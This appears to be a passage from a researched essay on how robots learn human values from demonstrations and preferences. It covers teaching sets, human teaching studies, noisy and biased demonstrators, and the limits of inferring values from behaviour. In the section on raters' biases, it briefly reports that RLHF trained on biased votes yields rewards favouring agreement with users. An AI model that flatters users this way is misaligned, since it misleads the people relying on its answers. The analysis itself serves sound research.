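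Finally, the teacher has to know the true weights. SCOT needs them from its first step. The more recent algorithm by Larian and colleagues also assumes a teacher who knows the weights and the dynamics of every training environment. In one of their domains, a grid with lava, the weights are −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. Most people know that a robot should stay off lava, but few could say that standing on it is as bad as taking 160 extra steps.

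A teacher who knows the weights hardly needs demonstrations if the learner can accept the weights as numbers. Brown and Niekum's grids have eight weights, which the teacher could send in 80 bits at ten bits each, while the 17 demonstrations take up to 142 bits. The smallest teaching set is still a useful benchmark because it shows what the best possible teacher could achieve, but a person who cannot write down the weights cannot compute that set.

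Brown and colleagues call such values implicit, meaning that a person can act on them or answer questions about them without being able to state them as a reward function. The case where both the human and the robot have only implicit values motivates their work, though they leave many questions about it to future research. In their driving study, they estimate the weights from the human's answers before selecting the test questions, so the human doesn't have to state the weights. This makes sense for verification, because one set of answers produces a test that works on any number of robots. It would not help a teacher in the same way, because software that has estimated the weights well enough to choose the best demonstrations has already learned what those demonstrations would teach.

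## What is lost when teachers pick their examples less well than an algorithm?

A person who cannot compute the smallest teaching set can still behave correctly and let the learner watch. How many extra demonstrations this takes depends on which situations the person happens to show. For example, a robot that fetches things across a garden might learn by watching its owner walk. The shortest way runs through a flower bed, and the owner walks around the bed unless the detour adds too many steps. Detours add between 1 and 100 steps, so the owner's limit is one of 101 whole numbers, from 0 to 100. Each walk is one demonstration.

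If the limit is 60 steps, the owner can teach it in two walks by taking a 60-step detour, then crossing the bed when the detour would be 61 steps. A robot that chooses the detours itself can halve the possible limits with each one, so it needs at most seven. If the detours are random, with every length equally likely, it takes 150 walks on average for both the 60-step and 61-step detours to come up. But the robot learns most of what it needs much earlier. After 19 random walks, the longest detour the owner took and the shortest one the owner refused are about ten steps apart on average, so the robot can only make small errors.

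Examples from a narrow range teach less than random ones. Suppose the owner only faces detours of up to 20 steps and takes them all. Every walk is a correct example, but together they show only that the limit is at least 20, which leaves 81 of the 101 candidates open. A thousand more such walks would rule out none of them, because taking the 20-step detour already implies everything the shorter ones show.

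### What people show when they teach

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested people on a task with the same structure. Their 31 participants sorted photographs of objects along a ruler by how easily one hand could pick them up, labelled each object graspable or not, and then taught the distinction to a robot with as few cards as they thought necessary. Two cards are enough, one just to each side of the dividing line, but nobody started there. Twenty participants began with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable, and the average lesson had about eight cards. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, so participants got no feedback about when to stop.

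Khan and colleagues give a reason to think that much of the difference between using eight cards and using two is not waste. The minimum of two assumes that the learner already knows which feature matters. Suppose the robot in the garden also records the weather, the time of day and the weight of its load. The 60-step and 61-step walks will differ in those respects too, and any of them could explain why the owner crossed the bed on one walk and not on the other. In their model, with ten features of which one matters, a learner that has seen two examples right at the boundary still guesses no better than a coin flip. If the two examples lie near opposite ends of the scale, its expected error falls to about 44%, and later examples should then move towards the boundary. By their formula, eight examples, four of each kind, remove about 99% of the uncertainty that the nine irrelevant features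 add. A teacher who could hold everything else constant between the two walks would still need only two examples, but few real situations allow that.

People also stop teaching too soon. *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) describes an experiment in which 24 people taught a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. Five examples, each a pair of paper shapes, are enough to teach this. Most participants stopped while rival definitions still fitted everything they had shown, and those who ruled them out used about twice the minimum number of examples. Only two of the 24 gave the best second example, which is another house with every irrelevant property changed. In a second experiment, participants who were given the optimal strategy as a three-step recipe taught much faster.

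Both studies concern concepts, but Cakmak and Lopes studied rewards and separated the choice of examples from the quality of the behaviour. Their online participants clicked a square on a map, and software drew the best route from there, so participants controlled only the starting point. They chose less informative starting points than the algorithm did. This matters because, in the same paper's simulations, random starting points required 8 to 16 times as many routes as the algorithm's. Participants chose more informative starting points when given an explanation of the idea behind the algorithm, that a good demonstration shows a real choice between alternatives.

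People do adapt their behaviour when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 60 people crossed grids with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or lose them two points. Half played only for their own points. The other half also earned whatever a second person would score after watching them. These teachers visited more of the safe colours and looped back over them, revisiting cells 1.38 times on average against 0.10 for the others. They scored as many points as the players who were not teaching, since safe tiles carried no penalty. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which did not account for teaching, inferred the reward more accurately from the teachers' walks than from the other players' walks. The experiment did not measure how many fewer walks the method would need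 as a result.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) uses a simulation to measure how much is lost when teachers don't know what other teachers have taught. In each round, the learner sees a pair of options and is told which is better. A learner that picks the pair without knowing the answer can expect to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, while a teacher who knows the answer can often rule out more. To bring its beliefs to a fixed level of agreement with the true reward, a learner that chose its own pairs needed about 1.6 rounds per feature, compared with about 0.8 when a teacher always knew what it had already learned. When four teachers took turns and none knew what the others had taught, the learner needed 1.1. With 20 features, these rates come to 32, 16 and 22 rounds, so the uncoordinated teachers saved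 about five-eighths as many rounds as the fully informed teacher.

Mirenzi and Admoni recovered part of the rest by having the learner start each teacher's turn with a statement about what it had learned, chosen to correct that teacher's beliefs about the learner. This brought the figure down to about 0.95. In an experiment with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated teacher to show a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, these statements also improved the final result, but only by 0.30 standard deviations compared with no statements, which is a small effect. The paper does not analyse the blocks in which the robot chose its own questions, so we still don't know whether real people keep any of the advantage over a learner that asks.

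### A learner that assumes good teaching

If teachers do choose well, a learner can get more out of each demonstration by asking why the teacher chose it. Brown and Niekum built such a learner, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). An ordinary Bayesian learner scores each candidate reward R by how probable the demonstrated actions would be if the teacher were pursuing R. BIO-IRL multiplies that score by a second factor, so the likelihood of a set of demonstrations D is

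P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) × ∏ P((s,a) | R),

where the product runs over the demonstrated state-action pairs. The information gap, gap(D, R), compares the lesson the learner received with the lesson a good teacher of R would have given. To compute it, the learner runs SCOT, the set-cover algorithm that picks demonstrations, on R and keeps as many of SCOT's demonstrations as the real teacher showed. It then measures how closely the inequalities from each lesson line up with the faces of R's cone, the set of rewards that lead to the same behaviour as R. The gap is the difference between the two measurements. The parameter λ expresses confidence in the teacher, and with λ = 0 the learner is an ordinary Bayesian one.

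Brown and Niekum illustrate the effect with a corridor of orange, white and black cells. A single short demonstration fits several policies, and the ordinary learner rates them all as equally likely. BIO-IRL favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and both as better than white, because it assumes that a good teacher who preferred black to everything else would have started the demonstration at the far left and continued all the way to the right.

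They also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated table where a teacher moves a ball into one of four corner bins. For each of 50 random rewards, SCOT chose the demonstrations and the learners received them one at a time. BIO-IRL learned more from each demonstration than the ordinary Bayesian learner did. This is the most favourable test possible for BIO-IRL, because it also uses SCOT to model what a good teacher would do.

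Suppose an ordinary owner has shown the robot a 20-step detour around the flower bed and nothing longer. If the limit were 60, a good teacher would have shown a 60-step detour, so a robot that trusts its teacher concludes that the limit is 20 and crosses the bed when the detour is 21 steps. A simplified version of the BIO-IRL formula shows how quickly this happens as λ increases. Let the gap be 0 if the demonstration marks one edge of a candidate limit, as the 20-step detour does for a limit of 20, and 1 if it marks neither. If all 81 remaining limits start out equally likely, the ordinary learner gives a limit of 20 a probability of 1.2%. That rises to 3.3% with λ = 1 and to 99.6% with λ = 10. Brown and Niekum use both values in their corridor example.

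In this case, the robot's certainty comes entirely from its assumption about teaching, and more walks with short detours would not correct it. If the true limit is equally likely to be any number from 20 to 100, a robot that settles on 20 is off by 40 steps on average, while one that settles on the middle value, 60, is off by about 20. The assumption can shorten the two-walk lesson by at most one walk.

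### Which mistake costs more

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines whether it is worse to mistake an ordinary person for a teacher or a teacher for an ordinary person. A literal human simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic human acts to inform a robot that expects literal behaviour. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is pedagogic. The human and the robot share one payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference.

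1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot.
2. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, so those two do at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot.
3. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so those two do at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot.

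Steps 2 and 3 together show that a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The inequalities allow ties and don't give the size of the difference, which is large in the garden. There, a literal robot with a careful teacher needs two walks where one might have been enough, but after the second it knows the limit exactly.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the walks that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot had to identify which of eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly. The theory predicts that the pedagogic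 robot should do better with people who are teaching, and it did in simulations with ideal teachers.

Many people in the teaching group did not teach as the pedagogic model predicts, but this only partly explains why the pedagogic robot did not beat the literal one. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot. Real people must therefore depart from the model in other ways that the researchers did not identify.

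A more accurate model of people did not help either. When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a blend of the two models, which predicted people's actions far better, its inferences were no more accurate. They also construct a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better leads to worse inferences. The better model matches how often people with each of two goals give an ambiguous demonstration, but the learner wrongly assumes that the two goals are equally common. The worse model's error happens to cancel this one. A robot can have several such wrong assumptions at once, so correcting one may not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to build simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

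### Asking and checking

A learner can also make up for the loss by asking about what the demonstrations left unclear. In the garden, the robot knows that 81 limits are still possible, so it can ask whether the owner would take a 60-step detour. Seven such questions are enough to find the exact limit, whereas a good teacher would have needed two walks to show it. This works because an ordinary learner, unlike BIO-IRL, keeps track of all 81 possible limits.

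The problem is harder when the demonstrations mislead the learner about some features, because it must then use its first questions to correct false beliefs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this for a robot arm that carries objects past people and hazards. It starts from a method that sorts features into those the person taught well, those the person taught poorly, and those irrelevant to the task, using statistical patterns in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what matters. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the poorly taught ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then asks the person to choose between two movements at a time, using the pairs it expects to be most informative, which mostly differ in the poorly taught features.

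In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations and had eight candidate features, four of which mattered. Measured by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest, the targeted method beat standard question selection by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two poorly taught features. In a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task, targeting the questions improved the result, and so did telling people which feature to attend to. Those participants reported much less physical effort than an earlier group that guided a robot arm by hand, though the difference in overall workload was not significant.

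Two things limit how much this restores. The robot in the human study received the true list of poorly taught features, so only the simulations tested the step that sorts well-taught features from poorly taught ones. When that step marked a well-taught feature as poorly taught, the robot discarded good information and was worse off until the answers replaced it. The method is also designed to find features the person neglected, and the garden owner neglected none. An owner who avoids the flower bed on every walk may look like someone who has taught that feature well, so a robot relying on this diagnosis might never ask about longer detours.

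The other remedy is for the teacher to check the learner. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a teacher who computes a teaching set from partly wrong beliefs about the learner. The learner gives each candidate rule a score and multiplies that score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the rule. Errors about the initial scores do limited damage. If the teacher's estimate of each initial score is within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the error the teacher aimed for, and the lesson needs no more examples than the best lesson for a target 1.5 times as strict.

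A teacher who is wrong about the learning rate η can leave the learner with a wrong rule. Suppose η is 0.5 but the teacher believes it is 0.9. The teacher expects three contradictions to cut a wrong rule's score to a thousandth, but they cut it only to an eighth. Reaching a thousandth would take ten. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any such overestimate there are tasks where the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. A teacher who underestimates η can go on giving examples long after the learner has learned the rule. Teachers who had labels for only some examples, or a slightly wrong idea of the learner's features, still did well in tests on telling moths from butterflies, where small changes in a picture's features rarely change its label.

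In their experiments, most failures came from stopping at the wrong time, so they recommend that the teacher measure the learner's actual progress during the lesson. Those checks make the lesson longer. When Cakmak and Thomaz counted the questions people asked the robot to test what it had learned, the lessons were three to five times as long as the optimal one.

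## What happens when demonstrations contain mistakes or biases?

So far, the garden owner has sometimes picked unhelpful walks, but every walk was right by the owner's own values. People also act against their own values. An owner in a hurry may cut across the flower bed when it would have been better to go around, and an owner who misjudges distances may take a detour that is too long. How much these errors hurt learning depends on whether they are random or tend in one direction.

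### One wrong walk

A learner that treats inequalities as hard constraints never revises a conclusion. In Brown and Niekum's white-and-grey grid, the correct walk shows that the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. Suppose the true ratio is ten, but the teacher walks through the grey cell by mistake. The learner concludes that the ratio is at most 2.539 and discards the true reward. Later walks can only rule out more rewards. If the learner also sees the correct walk, the only rewards left have a ratio of exactly 2.539, as they would if the two walks were equally good.

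In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove when a learner with a wrong model of how people act will still, given unlimited data, infer a reward with the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes people never err can't tolerate any departure from that assumption. A learner that assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often and err most when options are close in value, can tolerate much more. It needs only that the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. Random mistakes therefore need not prevent learning, but they increase the number of demonstrations required.

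### What random mistakes cost

Put the owner's limit at 40.5 steps, so that a 40-step detour is just worth taking and a 41-step one is not. An owner who never errs can teach this in two walks. Now let the owner be noisily rational with a sensitivity of 1 per step, so that the probability of taking a detour of k steps is

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + e^(k − 40.5)).

This owner almost never gets a 30-step detour wrong, but chooses correctly only 62% of the time at 40 steps and at 41. Walks are most informative when the two options are closest in value, which is also when people make the most mistakes. The owner gets both walks of the two-walk lesson right only 39% of the time. In 47% of cases one is wrong, and a learner that trusts it puts the limit too low or too high. In the remaining 14%, the two walks contradict each other.

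Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the information in one such choice as β²q(1 − q), where β is the sensitivity and q is the probability of the choice. At 40 steps this is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.235. After n walks, the estimated limit has a standard error of 1/√(0.235n), and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side. To place the limit between 40 and 41, the interval can reach only half a step each way, so

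n = (1.96 / 0.5)² / 0.235 ≈ 65.

A cruder method gives a similar figure. If the owner faces the 40-step detour repeatedly, it takes about 43 walks before the majority of the owner's choices is right 95% of the time, and the 41-step detour takes about another 43. The first method needs fewer walks because it pools the evidence from both detours.

The same formula gives the count under other conditions.

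| Owner's sensitivity | Detours shown | Precision | Walks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 40 and 41 steps | exact | 2 |
| 1 per step | 40 and 41 steps | half a step | 65 |
| 1 per step | 40 and 41 steps | one step | 16 |
| 1 per step | random, 1 to 100 steps | half a step | 1,540 |
| 0.1 per step | 40 and 41 steps | half a step | 6,150 |
| 0.1 per step | 40 and 41 steps | five steps | 62 |

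Much of the increase from 2 to 65 walks adds precision that hardly matters. An owner who wrongly refuses a 40-step detour loses half a step of value, and so does a robot that copies the mistake. The owner's sensitivity has a larger effect, because the number of walks needed grows with its inverse square. An owner who is one-tenth as sensitive needs nearly a hundred times as many walks for the same precision.

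These counts assume that the learner knows the sensitivity. If it sees only 40-step detours, it can't work out the sensitivity and the limit separately. An owner who takes them 62% of the time could have a limit of 40.5 and a sensitivity of 1, or a limit of 45 and a sensitivity of 0.1. Xing proves that no single comparison can separate the two, however often the person repeats it. Adding 41-step detours distinguishes these cases, because the owner would take them 38% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

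Assuming the wrong sensitivity does little harm when the learner estimates both the penalty for a step and the penalty for crossing the bed. A learner that assumes a sensitivity of 2 instead of 1 will halve both penalties, but the limit is their ratio, so it stays at 40.5. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, with unlimited data, a noisily rational learner with the wrong sensitivity still ranks all policies correctly.

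### Mistakes that lean one way

Now suppose the owner underestimates every detour by 10 steps. By the owner's own values the limit is still 40.5, but a 50-step detour looks like 40 steps, so the owner will probably take it. The probability of taking a detour of k steps becomes 1 / (1 + e^(k − 50.5)). An owner with perfect judgement and a limit of 50.5 would behave exactly the same way. After 65 well-chosen walks, the learner is 95% confident that the limit is within half a step of 50.5. More walks would increase that confidence but never reveal that the true limit is 40.5.

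A robot that learns this limit takes every detour of 41 to 50 steps, and a 50-step detour wastes 9.5 steps. If all lengths from 1 to 100 are equally likely, the robot wastes an average of half a step per walk. It does as well as the owner but can't do better, even though it measures distances correctly.

Some methods look for human input that the learner can't explain. Merker and colleagues, for example, describe robots that check how well their candidate rewards explain a person's behavior and flag what doesn't fit. Such a check wouldn't help here, because a limit of 50.5 fits the walks perfectly.

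*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Steinhardt and Evans, gives several cases in which a learner misreads mistaken or biased behaviour. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes the person knew this infers that they like walking. In a simulated case, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do it at once or never, so a learner that assumes rationality with random noise takes each day of waiting as evidence that she doesn't care, and after six days it is very confident of this. When she finally does the task, it attributes her behaviour mostly to noise and returns roughly to its initial estimate, having learned almost nothing from nine days of observation. A second learner, which allows for people overvaluing the near future, never becomes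 confident that Alice doesn't care.

A learner that fits behaviour more closely doesn't necessarily infer values better. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that concludes this person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. One that has the right goal but a few details wrong may predict less well, so a method that picks the most accurate predictor would pick the wrong values. Milli and Dragan similarly found that a more accurate model of human teachers gave no better inferences.

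### Could unlimited behaviour settle it?

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This table is the largest possible set of demonstrations, yet he considers the problem wide open.

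Christiano argues that if the goal is to act as well as the person, a more accurate model of the person is always better, and a perfect one produces a perfect mimic. To do better than the person, the machine must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. He writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." The table doesn't contain an error model, because it records what people do without marking which actions they would regret. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

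Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into theorems. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and bias. Observation reveals only the behaviour, and many pairs produce the same behaviour. An owner who walks round the bed up to 50 steps might have any of these descriptions:

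- The limit is 50.5 and the owner judges distances correctly.
- The limit is 40.5 and the owner underestimates each detour by 10 steps.
- The owner wants to trample the flowers and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The owner wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.

Any reward can be part of a planner-reward pair that fits the observed behaviour, since the planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever a robot with no further assumptions does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible loss.

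Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that works here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any correct description has to be able to generate the behaviour, and the fixed-habit description needs little more than that, so it is close to the shortest possible. The description with everything reversed is only slightly longer than the original, because the program needs two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite.

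Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would regard as sensible is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include many details about human error. For example, seeing an irrelevant number first changes how much people are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of their argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

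Assuming that people choose what they value more often than what they don't, which is called noisy rationality, would rule out the most absurd descriptions, such as the owner who wants to trample the flowers. This mild assumption doesn't help with the choice between 50.5 and 40.5, however. It favours the wrong answer, because the owner takes 45-step detours almost every time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't derive from observation. They are not pessimistic about finding some, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and so must already share such assumptions.

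One way to bring in an assumption of this kind is to ask the owner. If the owner paces out a 50-step detour and says "I wouldn't have gone round if I'd known", the learner has evidence that the detour was a mistake. It still has to assume that this later judgement counts for more than the earlier choice. That assumption seems right for distances but is less clearly right for values, because people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

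### How much damage does a wrong model do?

The learner will never have a perfect model of how the human behaves, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that when actions vary continuously, there is always a human whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, but whose reward the learner still gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards, so the error can be arbitrarily large if the candidate rewards are unbounded.

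In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours numbers near 0 or near 1 depending on a hidden parameter. If the person picks 0.9, the learner infers a preference for high numbers. But the person might be very strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 0.9, and only when the parameter is almost 0. If the interval is narrow enough, this bias hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, yet it makes the choice of 0.9 evidence of a preference for low numbers. They consider such a person contrived, because the bias has to occur exactly where the data happens to be.

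Their optimistic result excludes quirks of this kind. They require that the logarithm of each action's probability curve downwards, by at least some constant c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, an action that has started to become less attractive as a parameter rises can't become more attractive again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true behaviour and the model,

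where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits. A better model then guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

The owner who underestimates detours fits this pattern, since a misjudgement of 10 steps produces an error of 10 steps in the inferred limit, and a misjudgement of 5 produces an error of 5. But the guarantee is almost useless in the garden. The constant c is at most the smallest value of q(1 − q) for any detour and any candidate limit, and for a 100-step detour and a limit of 0 that value is below 10⁻⁴³. The bound divides by c, so it allows errors far larger than the whole range of limits. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, and they warn that relying on the bound there could hide catastrophically bad inferences.

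Their experiments support the optimistic view. In three small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about near rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the learner's model of these people. The researchers then collected flights from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. However, that estimate was a single number, and the researchers could build the better model because they already knew where the players were trying to land.

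Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the wrong distance between rewards, because two rewards can be nearly equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite order. Their own measure runs from 0, when two rewards rank every policy alike, to 1. They prove that if the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor by any amount, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, at which point the two rewards are almost unrelated. The same holds if the person and the learner disagree about what actions do, as when the owner misjudges a distance.

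This is because a reward can contain a large part that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a reward adds a bonus for entering each state and subtracts it on leaving, with the amounts set to cancel after discounting. The bonuses don't affect the behaviour of a person with exactly that discount factor. For a learner with a slightly different discount factor, they don't quite cancel, and the remainder grows with the size of the bonuses. If the bonuses are large enough, the remainder outweighs everything else in the reward.

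Rewards with huge self-cancelling parts may be rare, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards could exclude them. Allowing only rewards built from a few known features, as in the teaching results, may be enough to do this. The restriction helps only if the true reward also meets it.

Another proven result concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. If people are noisily rational, two rewards that rank policies in opposite order can produce almost identical behaviour, so a slight misreading can lead an AI to infer one reward instead of the other. This happens when choices are close to random. Confusing the two rewards does little harm if people choose almost at random because little is at stake, but it does great harm if the stakes are high and people haven't noticed them.

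### Raters who miss the difference

Xing studies that second possibility in stated preferences between two options, which companies use to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under the standard model, an even split between two answers means they are about equally good. Xing points out that one answer may be much worse in a way that takes effort to see, such as a subtle falsehood in fluent prose. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference the person would see on careful reflection, β is how much attention the person gives that pair, and η is a habitual lean, for example towards longer answers.

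When attention varies between pairs, unlimited data can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose A is truly best, B second and C worst, and raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But the standard method has to give each option a single score, and the large majority for B over C pushes B's score above A's. Xing also proves that for any set of scores, some combination of attention and habits reproduces the votes exactly. The result has the same form as Armstrong and Mindermann's, with attention and habit in place of the planner.

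Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. If every vote reflected one score per model, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. Among 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation broke this rule, compared with 2.5% expected from noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is small and might also come from pooling many people and prompts, so it is only weak evidence about attention.

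A second dataset, which bears more directly on the number of examples, contains 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the right answer was always known. Sensitivity varied sixfold between people. Since the number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of sensitivity, the least sensitive person would need to provide about 36 times as many as the most sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so a learner that recorded response times could better tell a close call from a clear one than a learner that saw only the choices.

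Raters' consistent biases are a more serious problem than inattention, because no amount of data averages them out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who favour answers that agree with the user's stated view. Even with unlimited votes from such raters and a model flexible enough to fit those votes exactly, the learned reward also favours agreement.

### Do better models of people bring the small counts back?

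The teaching-dimension results partly hold when mistakes are random. A learner that knows the owner's sensitivity needs 65 walks instead of two, or 16 if an error of one step is acceptable. Mistakes can also help the learner. An owner who never errs and never meets a detour longer than 38 steps can show only that the limit is at least 38. The noisy owner refuses the 38-step detour about 8% of the time, and from that rate a learner can place the limit at 40.5, to within half a step, after about 220 walks. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that a learner that knows which kind of irrationality a person has can infer the reward better than it could from an optimal expert.

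To correct for systematic mistakes, the learner has to know the bias. If it knows that the owner underestimates by 10 steps, it subtracts 10 from its estimate and the count is 65 again. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews such work, including models of people who overvalue the near future and people who avoid risk. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models people who plan only a little way ahead, so a machine can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. Each of these models corrects for errors its designers already knew about. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

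Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a correction for chatbot training. A language model estimates how likely it is that a rater's choice reflects a known bias, and the method lowers the sensitivity β for that choice accordingly, so that choices that are probably biased have little influence. They used questions that often elicit well-known errors, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. By default, three out of four training choices favoured the biased answer. The corrected model preferred the unbiased answer significantly more often than the uncorrected one and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

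The correction came from the judging model's knowledge of the biases, together with about 20 labelled examples per bias in the larger dataset, and not from the votes, most of which were wrong. The researchers also tuned the method using answers they could treat as correct. Similarly, a tape measure can show how far off the garden owner's estimates are. But if the owner is mistaken about how much the flowers are worth, the learner can check that only against the owner's other judgements, and must decide which of those to trust.

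## Are human values a weighted sum of a few known features?

The robot in the garden can learn a lot from one walk because it assumes the owner follows the same rule everywhere. If the owner takes a 40-step detour around one flower bed, the robot expects the owner to do the same tomorrow and at other beds. Modeling the reward as linear involves the same kind of assumption. Every demonstration is evidence about the same d weights, and those weights determine the score of every state, including states nobody has visited.

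Without that link, the robot learns much less from a demonstration. If the owner values each bed differently, for reasons the robot can't observe, a walk past one bed is evidence about that bed alone, and the robot needs 50 lessons for 50 beds. At the extreme, a learner that allows for an exception anywhere has to see every case before it can rule exceptions out.

### How the count grows

With fewer than d inequalities, at least one direction is parallel to all of their boundaries. The learner can move the weights any distance along it, forwards or backwards, without contradicting a demonstration, so the remaining candidates include rewards that are almost opposites. Confining the d weights to a narrow cone therefore takes at least d inequalities. A wider cone may be enough to teach the right policy in one environment, but a reward that has to work in many environments needs a narrow one.

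This isn't a problem with eight weights, as in Brown and Niekum's grids, where three moves that give three inequalities each could supply the minimum. But a weighted sum of eight features can express only simple preferences. Suppose someone likes music in the house and likes the baby to be asleep, but not both at once. A weighted sum adds the two scores and rates music during the baby's nap as best. The learner needs a third feature, "music while the baby sleeps", with a negative weight.

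A linear reward can represent any preference in this way if the list of features includes every combination that matters, but that list can be long. With 100 basic features there are 4,950 pairs, so the reward has 5,050 weights. The learner then needs at least 5,050 inequalities, or 1,684 single moves.

Results about classifiers show similar growth. A perceptron is a simple classifier that labels an example positive if a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, which is essentially the same test as the inequality for a demonstrated action. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron*, prove that its teaching dimension is proportional to d and give a teaching set of d + 1 examples. The first d − 1 lie exactly on the boundary, in different directions. The next points opposite to their sum, so no weights that tilt the boundary can satisfy all of these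 examples. The last shows which side is positive.

A kernel perceptron applies the same test to features computed from the inputs, such as all products of k inputs. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with those products as features, its teaching dimension is proportional to the number of products if enough suitable boundary examples exist. The table gives the number of products.

| Basic inputs | No products | Products of two | Products of three | Products of four |
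|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 220 | 715 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 171,700 | 4.4 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 167 million | 42 billion |

The products of two inputs include each input multiplied by itself. For a feature that is either present or absent, coded as 1 or 0, that product equals the feature itself, so 100 inputs give 5,050 here too.

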